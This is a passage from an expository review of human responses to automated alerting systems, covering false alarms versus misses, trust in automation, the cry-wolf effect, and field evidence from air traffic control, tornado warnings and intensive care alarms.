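Students with the neutral system also re-checked more often when the cue indicated no target, even though both cues were equally accurate and both errors carried the same penalty. This suggests that they were generally reluctant to risk a miss, an explanation that doesn't require any special effect of false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer also favour this explanation but say their experiment can't settle the question.

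### One process or two

One simple explanation of how people respond to a system's errors is that they have a single level of confidence in the system, which every error lowers. Another is that they keep separate expectations about its alerts and its silences. The finding that misses reduce reliance but leave compliance unchanged looks like evidence for separate expectations. Psychologists use the term "dissociation" for cases like this, where something changes one response but not the other.

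However, a single level of confidence can produce the same result. Suppose confidence runs from 0 to 10. Reliance starts to fall as soon as confidence drops below 10, but people comply fully with alerts until it drops below 5. Misses that reduce confidence to 7 will then lower only reliance, while false alarms that reduce it to 3 will lower both reliance and compliance. Dixon and colleagues found this pattern, and they acknowledge that their single dissociation is not enough to reject a single-process model.

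Better evidence would be a reversal, in which people comply more with one system but rely more on the other. A single level of confidence can't produce this if both compliance and reliance rise with confidence, because the system people had more confidence in would get at least as much of both.

The eye-tracking study contains such a reversal. Pilots with the miss-prone system looked at the gauges sooner after an alert, which indicates more compliance, but looked at them more during silence, which indicates less reliance. Agreement rates in the tracking experiment follow a similar pattern. Students accepted 100% of the miss-prone aid's true alerts and 93% of the alarm-prone aid's. But they accepted only 82% of the miss-prone aid's correct silences, compared with 92% of the alarm-prone aid's.

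Neither reversal is conclusive. Each of the two comparisons of reliance involved about 15 people and was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither would quite reach the usual 5% level on a two-tailed test. In the tracking experiment, the average tracking errors also suggest the opposite, that people relied less on the alarm-prone aid, although that difference wasn't significant.

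In *Examining Single- and Multiple-Process Theories of Trust in Automation*, Rice (2009) tested the two explanations with state-trace analysis, which plots compliance against reliance for many conditions. If a single process drives both responses, the points should lie on one rising curve, apart from chance variation. Points that can't fit on such a curve are evidence for more than one process.

Participants in Rice's experiment searched aerial photographs for weapons, with an aid that recommended an answer. The aid was either alarm-prone or miss-prone, and its reliability ranged from 55% to 100%. Unlike Dixon and colleagues, Rice found that each type of error affected both compliance and reliance. False alarms reduced compliance greatly and reliance slightly, while misses reduced reliance greatly and compliance slightly.

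Rice and Hunt (2009) used a similar task to compare four theoretical models in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*. They claim conclusive evidence that only a multiple-process model can explain the results. But the processes in such a model don't have to be independent. People may have separate expectations about alerts and silence, and a bad experience with one may still affect what they expect of the other, as Rice's smaller effects suggest.

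Other results show less overlap between responses to alerts and responses to silence. In an experiment with younger and older adults, people who encountered mostly false alarms gave too little weight to alerts and too much to silence, while people who encountered mostly misses did the opposite. If false alarms had simply lowered confidence in the whole system, the first group should have become warier of silence too. Older adults made the same adjustments as younger ones, but more slowly.

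On balance, the evidence favours separate expectations that influence each other. False alarms have affected reliance in several experiments, whereas misses have affected compliance less consistently.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. Their experiment supports this for the task they studied, but its conditions were extreme. The alarm-prone aid gave a false alarm on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The chance of a failure was 50% overall, 56% when this aid gave an alert, and 44% when the miss-prone aid was silent, so the alerts and the silence gave students almost no new information.

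However, the alarm-prone aid interrupted students 72 times and the miss-prone aid only 8 times, so some of the harm may have come from the number of alerts, whether or not they were true. Dixon and colleagues suggest that equalising the number of attention-grabbing events might remove the effect on reliance. Psychologists have also proposed that people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

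Both aids were also correct on only 60% of trials. Wickens and colleagues cite a review that put the threshold for useful automation at about 70%, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) gives 70% to 75%. It isn't surprising that aids below this level made people worse at their tasks. Wickens and colleagues reply that some aviation systems may be no more reliable than these aids, because they have to predict uncertain events.

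*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used less extreme thresholds. Its simulated mine-detection system had a d′ of 2.00 and was right on 83% of trials at both settings. In every 100 trials, one setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. A designer is more likely to face a choice like this than one between 32 false alarms and 32 misses.

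Even this comparison has a base rate of 50%, but most real alerting systems look for much rarer events. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumber misses at either threshold, so the loss of compliance could be a bigger problem in practice than laboratory experiments with equal numbers of errors suggest.

Misses in the laboratory have minor consequences. A student who missed a failure in the tracking experiment saw a red flash and might have lost part of a bonus, whereas a missed failure in an aircraft could kill people. In the first experiment of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), danger also had a pronounced effect on how people rated an AI system that failed to detect a person. Deciding which error is worse overall therefore requires weighing these consequences as well as comparing response times.

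The effect of false alarms on compliance also varies between tasks. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026), the warnings included false alarms as well as misses, and participants ignored them whether the system's reliability was high or low. The paper also cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. A designer therefore can't use the 1.69-second response from the tracking experiment to predict how slowly drivers will respond.

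By contrast, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) cites research indicating that misses typically reduce trust more than false alarms do. In a pharmacy, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a patient receiving the wrong pills. This is compatible with the Illinois experiments, which measured performance rather than stated trust. A pharmacist might consider a missed dispensing error far more serious than a false alarm and still respond more slowly to alerts after many false ones.

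## Why false alarms are seen and misses often are not

People can only react to errors they know about. If the warning light comes on while the pump is cool, the operator discovers the false alarm as soon as they look at the gauge. If the pump overheats and the light stays off, they discover the miss only if they happen to check the gauge or the pump breaks down.

The observability of an error is whether anyone discovers it, who does, and how soon. A false alarm prompts a check, which usually reveals the error straight away to the person who will have to answer the next alert. A miss is discovered only if someone checks a case that raised no alert or if harm follows, and by then it may be too late for the operator to learn from it. If screening software misses a tumour, the patient may go to a different hospital when symptoms appear, and the radiologist who relied on the software may never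 hear about the error.

False alarms can also stay hidden. A pilot who turns away as soon as a conflict alert sounds won't find out whether the other aircraft would have come close. But most operators will discover a much larger share of a system's false alarms than of its misses.

### How many misses a spot check finds

At the higher threshold in the 10,000-case example, the system gives 233 alerts and is silent in the other 9,767 cases. Suppose an operator checks every alert and a random 1% of the silent cases, and every check is accurate.

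| | What happened | What the operator finds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 153 | 153 |
| Misses | 20 | 0.2 |
| Share of known events that the system detected | 80% | 99.8% |

The operator sees all 153 false alarms. The roughly 98 checks of silent cases have about an 82% chance of finding no misses. To find five misses on average, the operator would have to check about 2,440 silent cases, which is a quarter of them and more than ten times the number of alerts. If misses are hard to spot even in the data, so that checks find only half of them, the number doubles to about 4,880.

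Reviewing only the alerts gives the correct PPV, 80 ÷ 233 or 34%, but doesn't show how many events the system missed. A reviewer who assumes that the known events are all the events will conclude that the system detects 100% of them, when it detects 80%. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

The same mistake can distort the choice of threshold. When a designer raises the threshold, there are fewer false alarms and more misses. Reviewers will notice only the drop in false alarms, so the system seems to improve. By this measure, a system that never gave an alert would be the best, because it would have no visible errors.

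Reviewers can correct the estimate by checking a random sample of the cases that raised no alert and scaling up the result, but the sample has to be large. If there are 20 misses and reviewers check 1% of these cases, they will usually find no misses and estimate that there are none. About one time in six, they will find a single miss and estimate that there are 100.

Operators who learn from experience have a similar problem, because their own behaviour determines which errors they see. An operator who never checks while the system is silent will find no misses, and so has no reason to start checking. Checking more often reveals more misses, which may lead the operator to think the system is getting worse when it has not changed.

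### An experiment with unannounced misses

*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) tested how people respond to misses that nobody points out. Sixty students played a mining game in which they collected three minerals a second by keeping the mouse inside a moving box. They could also switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was full. They gained 100 minerals for responding to a full cart and lost 50 for responding to one that wasn't full.

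An automated aid sounded a tone when it detected a full cart. Four groups used aids with the same sensitivity (a d′ of 2.32) but different thresholds, so hit rates ranged from 67% to 91% and false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%. The students knew from a short introduction that the aid could miss a full cart, but nothing during the game showed them when it had missed one.

The groups did not differ detectably in how many unprompted checks they made, even though one aid missed 33% of full carts and another missed 9%. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that students might have adjusted to the misses if the game had announced them.

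That is plausible, but the false alarms had no detectable effect on responses either, and students saw those whenever they answered a tone. They answered about 97% of tones overall, and neither this rate nor their speed differed significantly between groups. A simpler explanation is that students lost little by checking. They lost six minerals by looking at the cart for two seconds and could gain 100, so it made sense to keep looking whatever the aid was like. Zuniga and colleagues built a computer model that learnt only from the reward of finding a full cart, and it reproduced the students' pattern of checks fairly well. The experiment therefore can't show how much it mattered that the misses were invisible.

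### Three explanations for the wider harm of false alarms

The visibility of false alarms might also explain why they often reduce reliance as well as compliance. In the tracking experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid was prone to false alarms tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, even while the aid was silent. The researchers offer three possible explanations.

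One possible explanation is that the alarm-prone aid gave spoken alerts more often than the others, and a sudden sound can pull attention away from a visual task. However, tracking was scored only before any alert, so the voice could not have interrupted the tracking scored in that trial. This explanation works only if the disruption carried over from one trial to the next.

False alarms are often more salient than misses, meaning that they catch a person's attention more strongly. Dixon and colleagues point out that an operator can recognise a false alarm immediately, while a miss might go unnoticed until the end of the trial or even after it. Because false alarms are also annoying, they may lower trust in the whole system. People may then see it as generally prone to error and stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silences.

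Students may also simply have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, without losing any trust in the aid's silence.

The salience explanation does not fit this experiment well, because students spotted the misses at least as well as the false alarms. They caught about 30 of the 32 failures that the miss-prone aid missed. They rejected only about 21 of the alarm-prone aid's 32 false alarms and learned about the other 11 from the red flash at the end of the trial.

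But a student who spots a failure on the gauge may not think of it as the aid's mistake. A false alarm is something the aid does, whereas to notice a miss, the student has to remember that the aid should have given an alert and didn't. Someone busy with a joystick may just press the button and carry on. Salience could therefore matter even when both errors are equally easy to discover.

### Making both errors equally visible

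If false alarms do more harm only because they are easier to perceive, the difference should disappear when an experimenter presents both errors in the same way. Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing*, tested this by having participants screen X-ray images of baggage in a simulated task. The aid gave its judgement in a text message at the start of every trial, whether or not it had detected a target. A second message at the end gave feedback on the participant's response. A miss was therefore as easy to see as a false alarm, and the two did not differ in sound.

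Participants still performed worse, and used the aid less, when it was prone to false alarms than when it was equally reliable but prone to misses.

In a second experiment, Rice and McCarley worded false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, which reduced the difference between the effects of the two errors. They conclude that false alarms have more "cognitive salience" than misses, meaning that people give them more weight even when they are no easier to perceive. This may be because people remember a definite claim that turns out to be false better than a failure to make one.

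Rice and McCarley suggest that designers could encourage better use of imperfect aids through wording. But a designer can't reword only the false alarms, because the system can't distinguish them from true alerts. The true alerts would have to be more neutral too, and in an emergency that might lose more time than it saved.

The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues also made false alarms and misses equally visible, and a lower PPV still reduced reliance. The researchers conclude that the simple version of the salience explanation can't explain this result. Sounds capturing attention and people looking at the data in advance can't explain it either, because a coloured cue came before every image.

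Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention when the system indicates a target, making errors on those trials more vivid. They also suggest that reliance is fragile because people fear causing a miss. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking participants afterwards how many red and green cues had been wrong. If errors after red cues are more vivid, people should overestimate them compared with errors after green cues. Fear of a miss could make people cautious even if their estimates were accurate.

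Wiczorek and Meyer, who lean towards fear as the explanation, recommend that the neutral system in future experiments have positive and negative predictive values of at least 95% instead of 80%. At 80%, people may already consider silence too unreliable to depend on, so it is hard to tell whether false alarms have reduced their reliance further.

The difference between the effects of the two errors also doesn't always appear. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* describes an attempt to replicate it, again with simulated baggage screening. A points system encouraged some participants to report targets readily, others to be cautious, and others to be neutral. All three groups gave "target present" responses faster with the miss-prone aid than with the alarm-prone one. We would expect this from compliance alone, since a miss-prone aid's alerts are more likely to be correct.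 Neither response times nor accuracy showed that false alarms were generally more harmful than misses.

In at least some tasks, false alarms can therefore do wider harm than misses even when both are equally visible. A difference in visibility could still increase that harm in ordinary alarm systems, where a miss produces no message or feedback.

### Misses that anyone can see

Some misses are obvious as soon as they happen. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), Romy Müller questions whether false alarms are still the more damaging error when people can see all of a system's mistakes. She cites Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), who ran two experiments on a target detection task with an automated aid.

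In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on trials that people found easy or on trials they found difficult. In the second, the aid made either misses or false alarms, and these errors occurred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones.

In both experiments, people who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they most needed help. They became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult trials. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

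These participants seem to have reasoned that an aid that fails on an easy item will also do badly on hard ones. That would be a sensible inference about a person, but different items may be difficult for a machine, so an error that looks absurd to a human can be poor evidence of how well the machine does on other items. Madhavan and her colleagues recommend telling operators specifically what an aid can't do, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own more realistically.

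An operator who looks at the data will notice that the system missed a target if the target is easy to see, but may overlook it too if it is hard to see. The misses that operators discover for themselves are therefore disproportionately misses of easy targets, which damage trust the most.

In Müller's own experiments, participants could see every error. Each of the three experiments had 33 participants, who were not chosen for expertise in railways or AI. They watched sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone an AI system had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100 and explained each rating in writing.

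In the second experiment, the average rating was 95 when the system detected everyone, 79 when it also highlighted an object that wasn't a person, and 65 when it missed someone. But the difference between the two errors depended on where they occurred:

| Position of the missed person or wrongly highlighted object | Rating after a miss | Rating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, less than 40 m away | 38.3 | not tested |
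| Outside its path, less than 40 m away | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outside its path, 40 to 80 m away | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Outside its path, more than 80 m away | 80.1 | 81.8 |

Outside the train's path, participants rated misses significantly lower than false alarms only when the person was close. At greater distances, they rated the two errors about the same. They gave the lowest ratings to misses of someone on the track just ahead. Only two sequences had a wrongly highlighted object in the train's path, which was too few for a comparison. We therefore don't know how participants would have rated a false alarm there, which might make a train brake unnecessarily.

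Müller had told the participants that the system's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. They still marked it down most heavily when the person it missed was in danger. This suggests that they were rating how well the system would prevent a collision rather than how well it detected people.

Obvious misses led to lower ratings than understandable ones. In the first experiment, the average rating was 66 when the missed person was hard to see or identify and 54 when they were in plain sight. Müller notes that this difference has other possible causes. People who were hard to see also tended to be further away, where a train might still be able to brake. In many of the plain-sight cases, the system lost someone it had already detected, which may have seemed worse than detecting them late.

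The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether it occurs alongside a miss. A false alarm alone lowered the average rating by about 16 points in the second experiment, but adding one to a miss lowered it by only about 6 more points in the third. Müller describes an earlier fault-detection experiment with the opposite result. It measured how well people performed with the AI's help, and the two errors together reduced performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. People often failed to spot the miss, perhaps because a highlight in the wrong place drew their attention away from the real fault. If so, false alarms can make misses even harder to notice.

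Participants gave the system little credit for correctly ignoring objects. They mentioned this in only 2.5% of their explanations in the first experiment, which had no false alarms, and 7.6% in the second, which had some. They mentioned correct detections in 62.5% and 73.4% of explanations, respectively. Operators may be even less likely to notice when an ordinary alarm system is correctly silent, because nobody asks them to review it.

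Müller's participants rated the system but did not have to depend on it, so their ratings don't measure how much a train driver would check after seeing it miss someone. The ratings show that when someone is in immediate danger, a visible miss can lower people's opinion of a system more than a false alarm does. When the danger is remote, the two errors lower it by about the same amount, which is closer to what Madhavan and her colleagues found.

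In everyday use, operators often learn of a miss because it caused harm. An operator may therefore see hundreds of false alarms and no misses, then learn of a single miss that injured someone. At the higher threshold in the 10,000-case example, about one silence in 490 is a miss, so discovering one does not indicate that the system has become less reliable, though few operators are likely to see it that way after an injury.

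## The cry-wolf effect

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises the alarm about a wolf so often for fun that the villagers ignore him when a wolf really comes. In *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz examined how warnings lose credibility when the predicted threats do not appear. Researchers now use "cry-wolf effect" to mean that people who have experienced false alarms respond to alerts more slowly or less often, even when the alerts are true.

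People show a cry-wolf effect only if they ignore some true alerts, so a researcher who counts ignored alerts also has to find out which were true.

### Slower responses, fewer responses and switching off

The mildest form of the effect is a slower response. For example, the drone pilots with the alarm-prone system were slow to look at the gauges after an alert. The harm from a delay depends on how much time there is to respond to the event.

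People may also leave some alerts unanswered. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and students ignored more alarms when a smaller share were true.

Finally, people can silence a system or switch it off, which turns every later hit into a miss. At the low threshold in the 10,000-case example, an operator who answers a random half of the alerts will still respond to about 47 of the 95 events the system detects, whereas one who has switched it off will respond only to events they notice themselves. Anyone else who depends on the alarm also loses it.

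### Alarm fatigue, habituation and good judgement

People can also respond less because of alarm fatigue, a term hospital staff often use. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* defines it as desensitisation and weaker responses after many repeated or simultaneous alarms. The alarms don't have to be false. The paper cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms a day in intensive care, or about one every 90 seconds, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% were false. Removing every false alarm would still leave more than 800 a day.

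Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains, whatever they believe about them. An operator can get used to an alarm tone in the same way, even if it has never sounded a false alarm.

In principle, different remedies should work for each problem:

| | Fewer alerts, same PPV | Same number of alerts, higher PPV | A new sound |
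|---|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Little help | Should help | Little help |
| Alarm fatigue | Should help | Little help | Little help |
| Habituation | Should help | Little help | Should help for a while |

A system with many false alarms usually gives many alerts with the same sound, so all three can occur together. Few field studies can separate them.

An operator may also ignore unreliable alerts because ignoring them is the best policy. If the operator can't check a system's alerts, and its PPV is below the cut-off set by the relative harm of answering a false alert and ignoring a true one, answering the alerts does more harm than good. Ignoring them still fits the definition of the cry-wolf effect, and true alerts still go unanswered, but the operator isn't being careless. Telling the operator to be more diligent would make the overall result worse.

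### Where responses slow down in the laboratory

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) tested how a warning's positive predictive value (PPV) affects how quickly people respond to it. Participants did a background tracking task, and the researchers used bonuses and penalties to encourage both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings. Neglecting the tracking task to respond to a false alarm could therefore reduce a participant's reward.

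Manzey and colleagues found that most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and most were slow at 0.25, the lowest value in the experiment. At middle-to-low values, response times formed two clusters, one quick and one slow, so an average would describe few of the actual responses.

Getty and his co-authors found that these strategies were "essentially optimal" for the experiment's rewards. The rule from the section on compliance gives a rough estimate of the losses involved. At a PPV of 0.39 there are about 1.6 false alarms for every true one, and at 0.25 there are three. If it was right to respond quickly at the first value and slowly at the second, responding late to a true warning must have reduced the reward by between about 1.6 and 3 times as much as interrupting the tracking for a false one. Quick and slow responses are about equally good near the PPV where these expected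 losses balance, which may be why both were common there.

The figures of 0.39 and 0.25 are therefore specific to this experiment and its payments. If a late response had cost 20 times as much as a needless interruption, participants following the same rule would have responded quickly to far less reliable warnings.

False alarms do not always make people perform worse overall. Wickens and Colcombe found that a cockpit warning with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the pilots' other task. They conclude that designers can justify a higher false-alarm rate because miss-prone systems appear to be harmful.

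### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to come too close together. Some people have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in records of real traffic in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009). They examined aircraft tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

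Controllers at centres with more false alerts did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by members of the same team, covered 497 alerts at five facilities. It also found no link between the share of false alerts and loss of separation, which is when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

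Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves, so many alerts were for problems they had already solved. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an earlier analysis of control-room data, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. A low response rate in this job is therefore poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

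The number of alerts controllers needed is also hard to determine. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 44% of those near airports were nuisance alerts. But they based the estimate partly on controllers' responses, so they could have counted an important alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it. The estimate therefore can't show whether false alerts led controllers to neglect true ones.

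The result from Wickens and his co-authors also conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it first appears to. If 28% to 58% of alerts were false, the PPV was between 0.42 and 0.72, which is within the range where Getty's participants responded quickly. The result differs more from the student tracking experiment, where false alarms slowed responses at a PPV of 0.56. Those students had to read a difficult gauge after each alert, whereas the controllers already had a picture of the traffic.

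When conflicts were difficult to visualise, however, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts. Anticipation may therefore protect controllers only from conflicts they can visualise.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a far less reliable system in West African upper airspace. Over 11 months it gave 315 short-term conflict alerts, which are meant to be one of the last defences against a collision. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 of them false, so the PPV was about 0.6%. In 229 cases the software had treated two position signals from the same plane as two planes. In another 29 cases there was no aircraft.

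Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. About 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, while 27% said they simply inhibited them because there were so many. About 73% of the controllers said the false alerts increased their workload. The system gave only about one alert a day, so the number of alerts can hardly explain why a quarter of the controllers inhibited them.

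No incidents occurred during those 11 months. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts and used other, more reliable alerts, including one that compares flight plans well in advance. But only two alerts in the whole period were true, too few to show how controllers treat true alerts. The survey also recorded what controllers said they usually do, not how quickly they responded.

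### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals 1 minus the PPV. If the laboratory results applied directly, many people would be slow to take shelter.

Older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no cry-wolf effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, reopened the question by comparing casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. This evidence is important because it measures the harm that warnings are supposed to prevent, but it doesn't show what the victims did when they heard the warning.

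In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) conducted 804 telephone interviews about how people behaved during 17 weather events, each within a month of the event. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over about three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. Based on the published coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

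Yet these people had little idea how often the warnings were false. When Trainor and colleagues asked them to rate the frequency of false alarms on a scale from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they had acted. So if false alarms changed their behaviour, the change didn't come from a belief they could report.

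The researchers urge caution, with good reason. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach completed the survey. Each county had a single false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews supplied at most 17 different values. Other differences between the counties, such as how easily people could reach a shelter, might explain part of the pattern.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. It used four online surveys with about 4,160 residents of the southeastern United States. On average, participants guessed that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false, while the real average for their counties was about 87%.

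Small sample sizes don't seem to be the main reason for these null results. A rough calculation from the published odds ratios and p-values suggests that a ratio ten points higher could have lowered the odds of action by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Both limits are well below the 18% in the earlier study.

Measurement error may explain some of the disagreement, because a noisy measure makes a real effect look smaller than it is. Counties averaged only about 13 warnings in the five years that Lim and colleagues examined, so chance had a large influence on each county's false alarm ratio. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

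Participants who estimated a higher false-alarm ratio were slightly more likely to say they had acted. A likely explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously, since believing that warnings are false is unlikely to make people shelter. However, Lim and colleagues cite another survey in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, so even the direction of the relationship is uncertain.

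Tornado warnings also differ from most alerts in that people may never discover that one was false. An operator can check whether a pump is really overheating, but the public often has no such check. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a warning was false, or why. A resident who hears a siren and then nothing more may assume that the tornado touched down a few miles away.

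### Hospital alarms

Intensive care nurses report many of the behaviours expected from the cry-wolf effect. In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review also reports that time spent managing alarms, particularly false ones, reduces nurses' trust in the equipment and often leads them to turn alarms off. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes similar reactions among staff, including responding slowly to alarms and disabling them.

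These reports show that silencing alarms is common, but not how often it is a mistake. For example, if moving a patient disturbs a sensor and sets off an alarm, a nurse at the bedside can safely silence it. To measure the cry-wolf effect, researchers would need to record how quickly nurses respond to true alarms and compare those times between units with different shares of false alarms.

They would also have to agree on what counts as false. One paper gives a figure of 15.3%, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites 72%, and the paper on alarm context cites 80% to 99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant. Different definitions could explain much of the gap. If a patient's oxygen level drops for a few seconds and then recovers, the alarm is accurate, but the nurse has nothing to do. This is called a nuisance alarm, and it interrupts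 the nurse as much as a false one.

The paper on neonatal and paediatric units also cites a finding that fatigue increased when the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%. This fits a cry-wolf effect, but it could equally be ordinary alarm fatigue if the extra false alarms raised the total number of alarms. Greater fatigue also doesn't necessarily mean a slower response to true alarms.

### Why the findings differ

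How people respond to false alarms depends a lot on what other information they have. Participants in many experiments have only the alert to go on, and Manzey and colleagues found that participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could cross-check them. Controllers can check an alert against their traffic display. People under a tornado warning can look at the sky or turn on the television, and 55% of those surveyed by Lim and colleagues agreed that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Checking may save them from sheltering needlessly, but a fast-moving tornado may not leave them time to do it.

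High stakes also make it sensible to respond to alerts that are often false. If three in four tornado warnings are false, sheltering is worthwhile when being caught unprotected is more than three times as bad as sheltering for nothing. Even a true warning covers many homes that the tornado will not hit. If the tornado hits one in 100 of the warned homes, each household's risk is only 1 in 400 per warning, and being caught unprotected must be about 400 times as bad to justify sheltering. Many people would still shelter, because being caught unprotected could kill them. A student who stands to lose a few points has much less reason to respond to an unreliable alert.

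Professional duty probably matters too. Controllers are accountable for separating aircraft, and ignoring a true alert could kill many people and end the controller's career. But duty can't be the whole explanation, because nurses are also responsible for their patients and still report silencing alarms. A nurse who hears 40 alarms an hour may be unable to investigate them all, however conscientious they are, while the West African controllers had only about one false alert a day.

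People may also forgive false alarms they understand. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described it as a warning issued without good cause, and a few called it a lie. Lim and colleagues found that people felt much more relief and gratitude when a warning proved false than during it, while their anger didn't change. About 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% also agreed that they became more critical.

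The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust. The advice is reasonable, but there is little evidence that it changes behaviour. In the study by Trainor and colleagues, how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took protective action, and people may not respond to a false alarm in the way they say they would.

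Understanding why false alarms happen probably helps most when people can recognise the cause of a particular one. The West African controllers knew that closing an aircraft's flight record just before the aircraft left their airspace could trigger a false alert. A controller who has just done this can dismiss the alert without concluding that other alerts are false too.

### Recovery when false alarms become rarer

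Researchers know little about whether people recover from the cry-wolf effect. Most studies compare people who have had different proportions of false alarms, and don't follow the same people as a system improves. Trainor and colleagues list as open questions how long a false alarm influences people and how a correct warning changes that influence.

Changes to the US tornado warning system do not provide a good test of the cry-wolf effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that a new focus on false alarms followed a survey in Joplin, Missouri, where frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent. Between 2011 and 2015, the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%.

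If each detected tornado had one warning, there were about 203 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes in 2011 and about 135 in 2015. Residents would have heard a third fewer false alarms, which might relieve alarm fatigue. But forecasters also issued fewer true warnings, so the share of warnings that came true (the PPV) rose only from 27% to 30%, and people who judged warnings by that share would hardly have noticed the change.

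Even a large improvement in PPV may take time to change behaviour. Suppose an operator has answered all 963 alerts in the 10,000-case example at the low threshold, when the PPV was about 10%. The designer then raises the threshold, and 80 of the next 233 alerts are true, a PPV of about 34%. An operator who gives all past alerts equal weight will estimate the PPV at only about 15%, because the old alerts outnumber the new ones. An operator who remembers only the last few dozen alerts will adjust much sooner.

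Both of these operators still find out whether alerts are true. People who have stopped answering alerts learn nothing from improved alerts, and those who have switched the alarm off don't hear them. They will notice the improvement only if somebody tells them or persuades them to try the system again.

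## Probability matching and other ways of answering unreliable alarms

Suppose 70% of a system's alerts are true and the operator can't tell which ones. Some operators might answer about 70% of the alerts. Psychologists call this probability matching, because the operators respond to about the same share of alerts as they believe are correct. Others might answer every alert. This is an example of extreme responding, which means answering nearly all alerts or nearly none.

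If 70% of alerts are true, an operator who checks every alert and answers only the true ones will answer 70% of them, the same rate that probability matching would produce. A response rate equal to the PPV is therefore evidence of matching only if people can't check the alerts and have no other information about whether they are true.

### What matching costs

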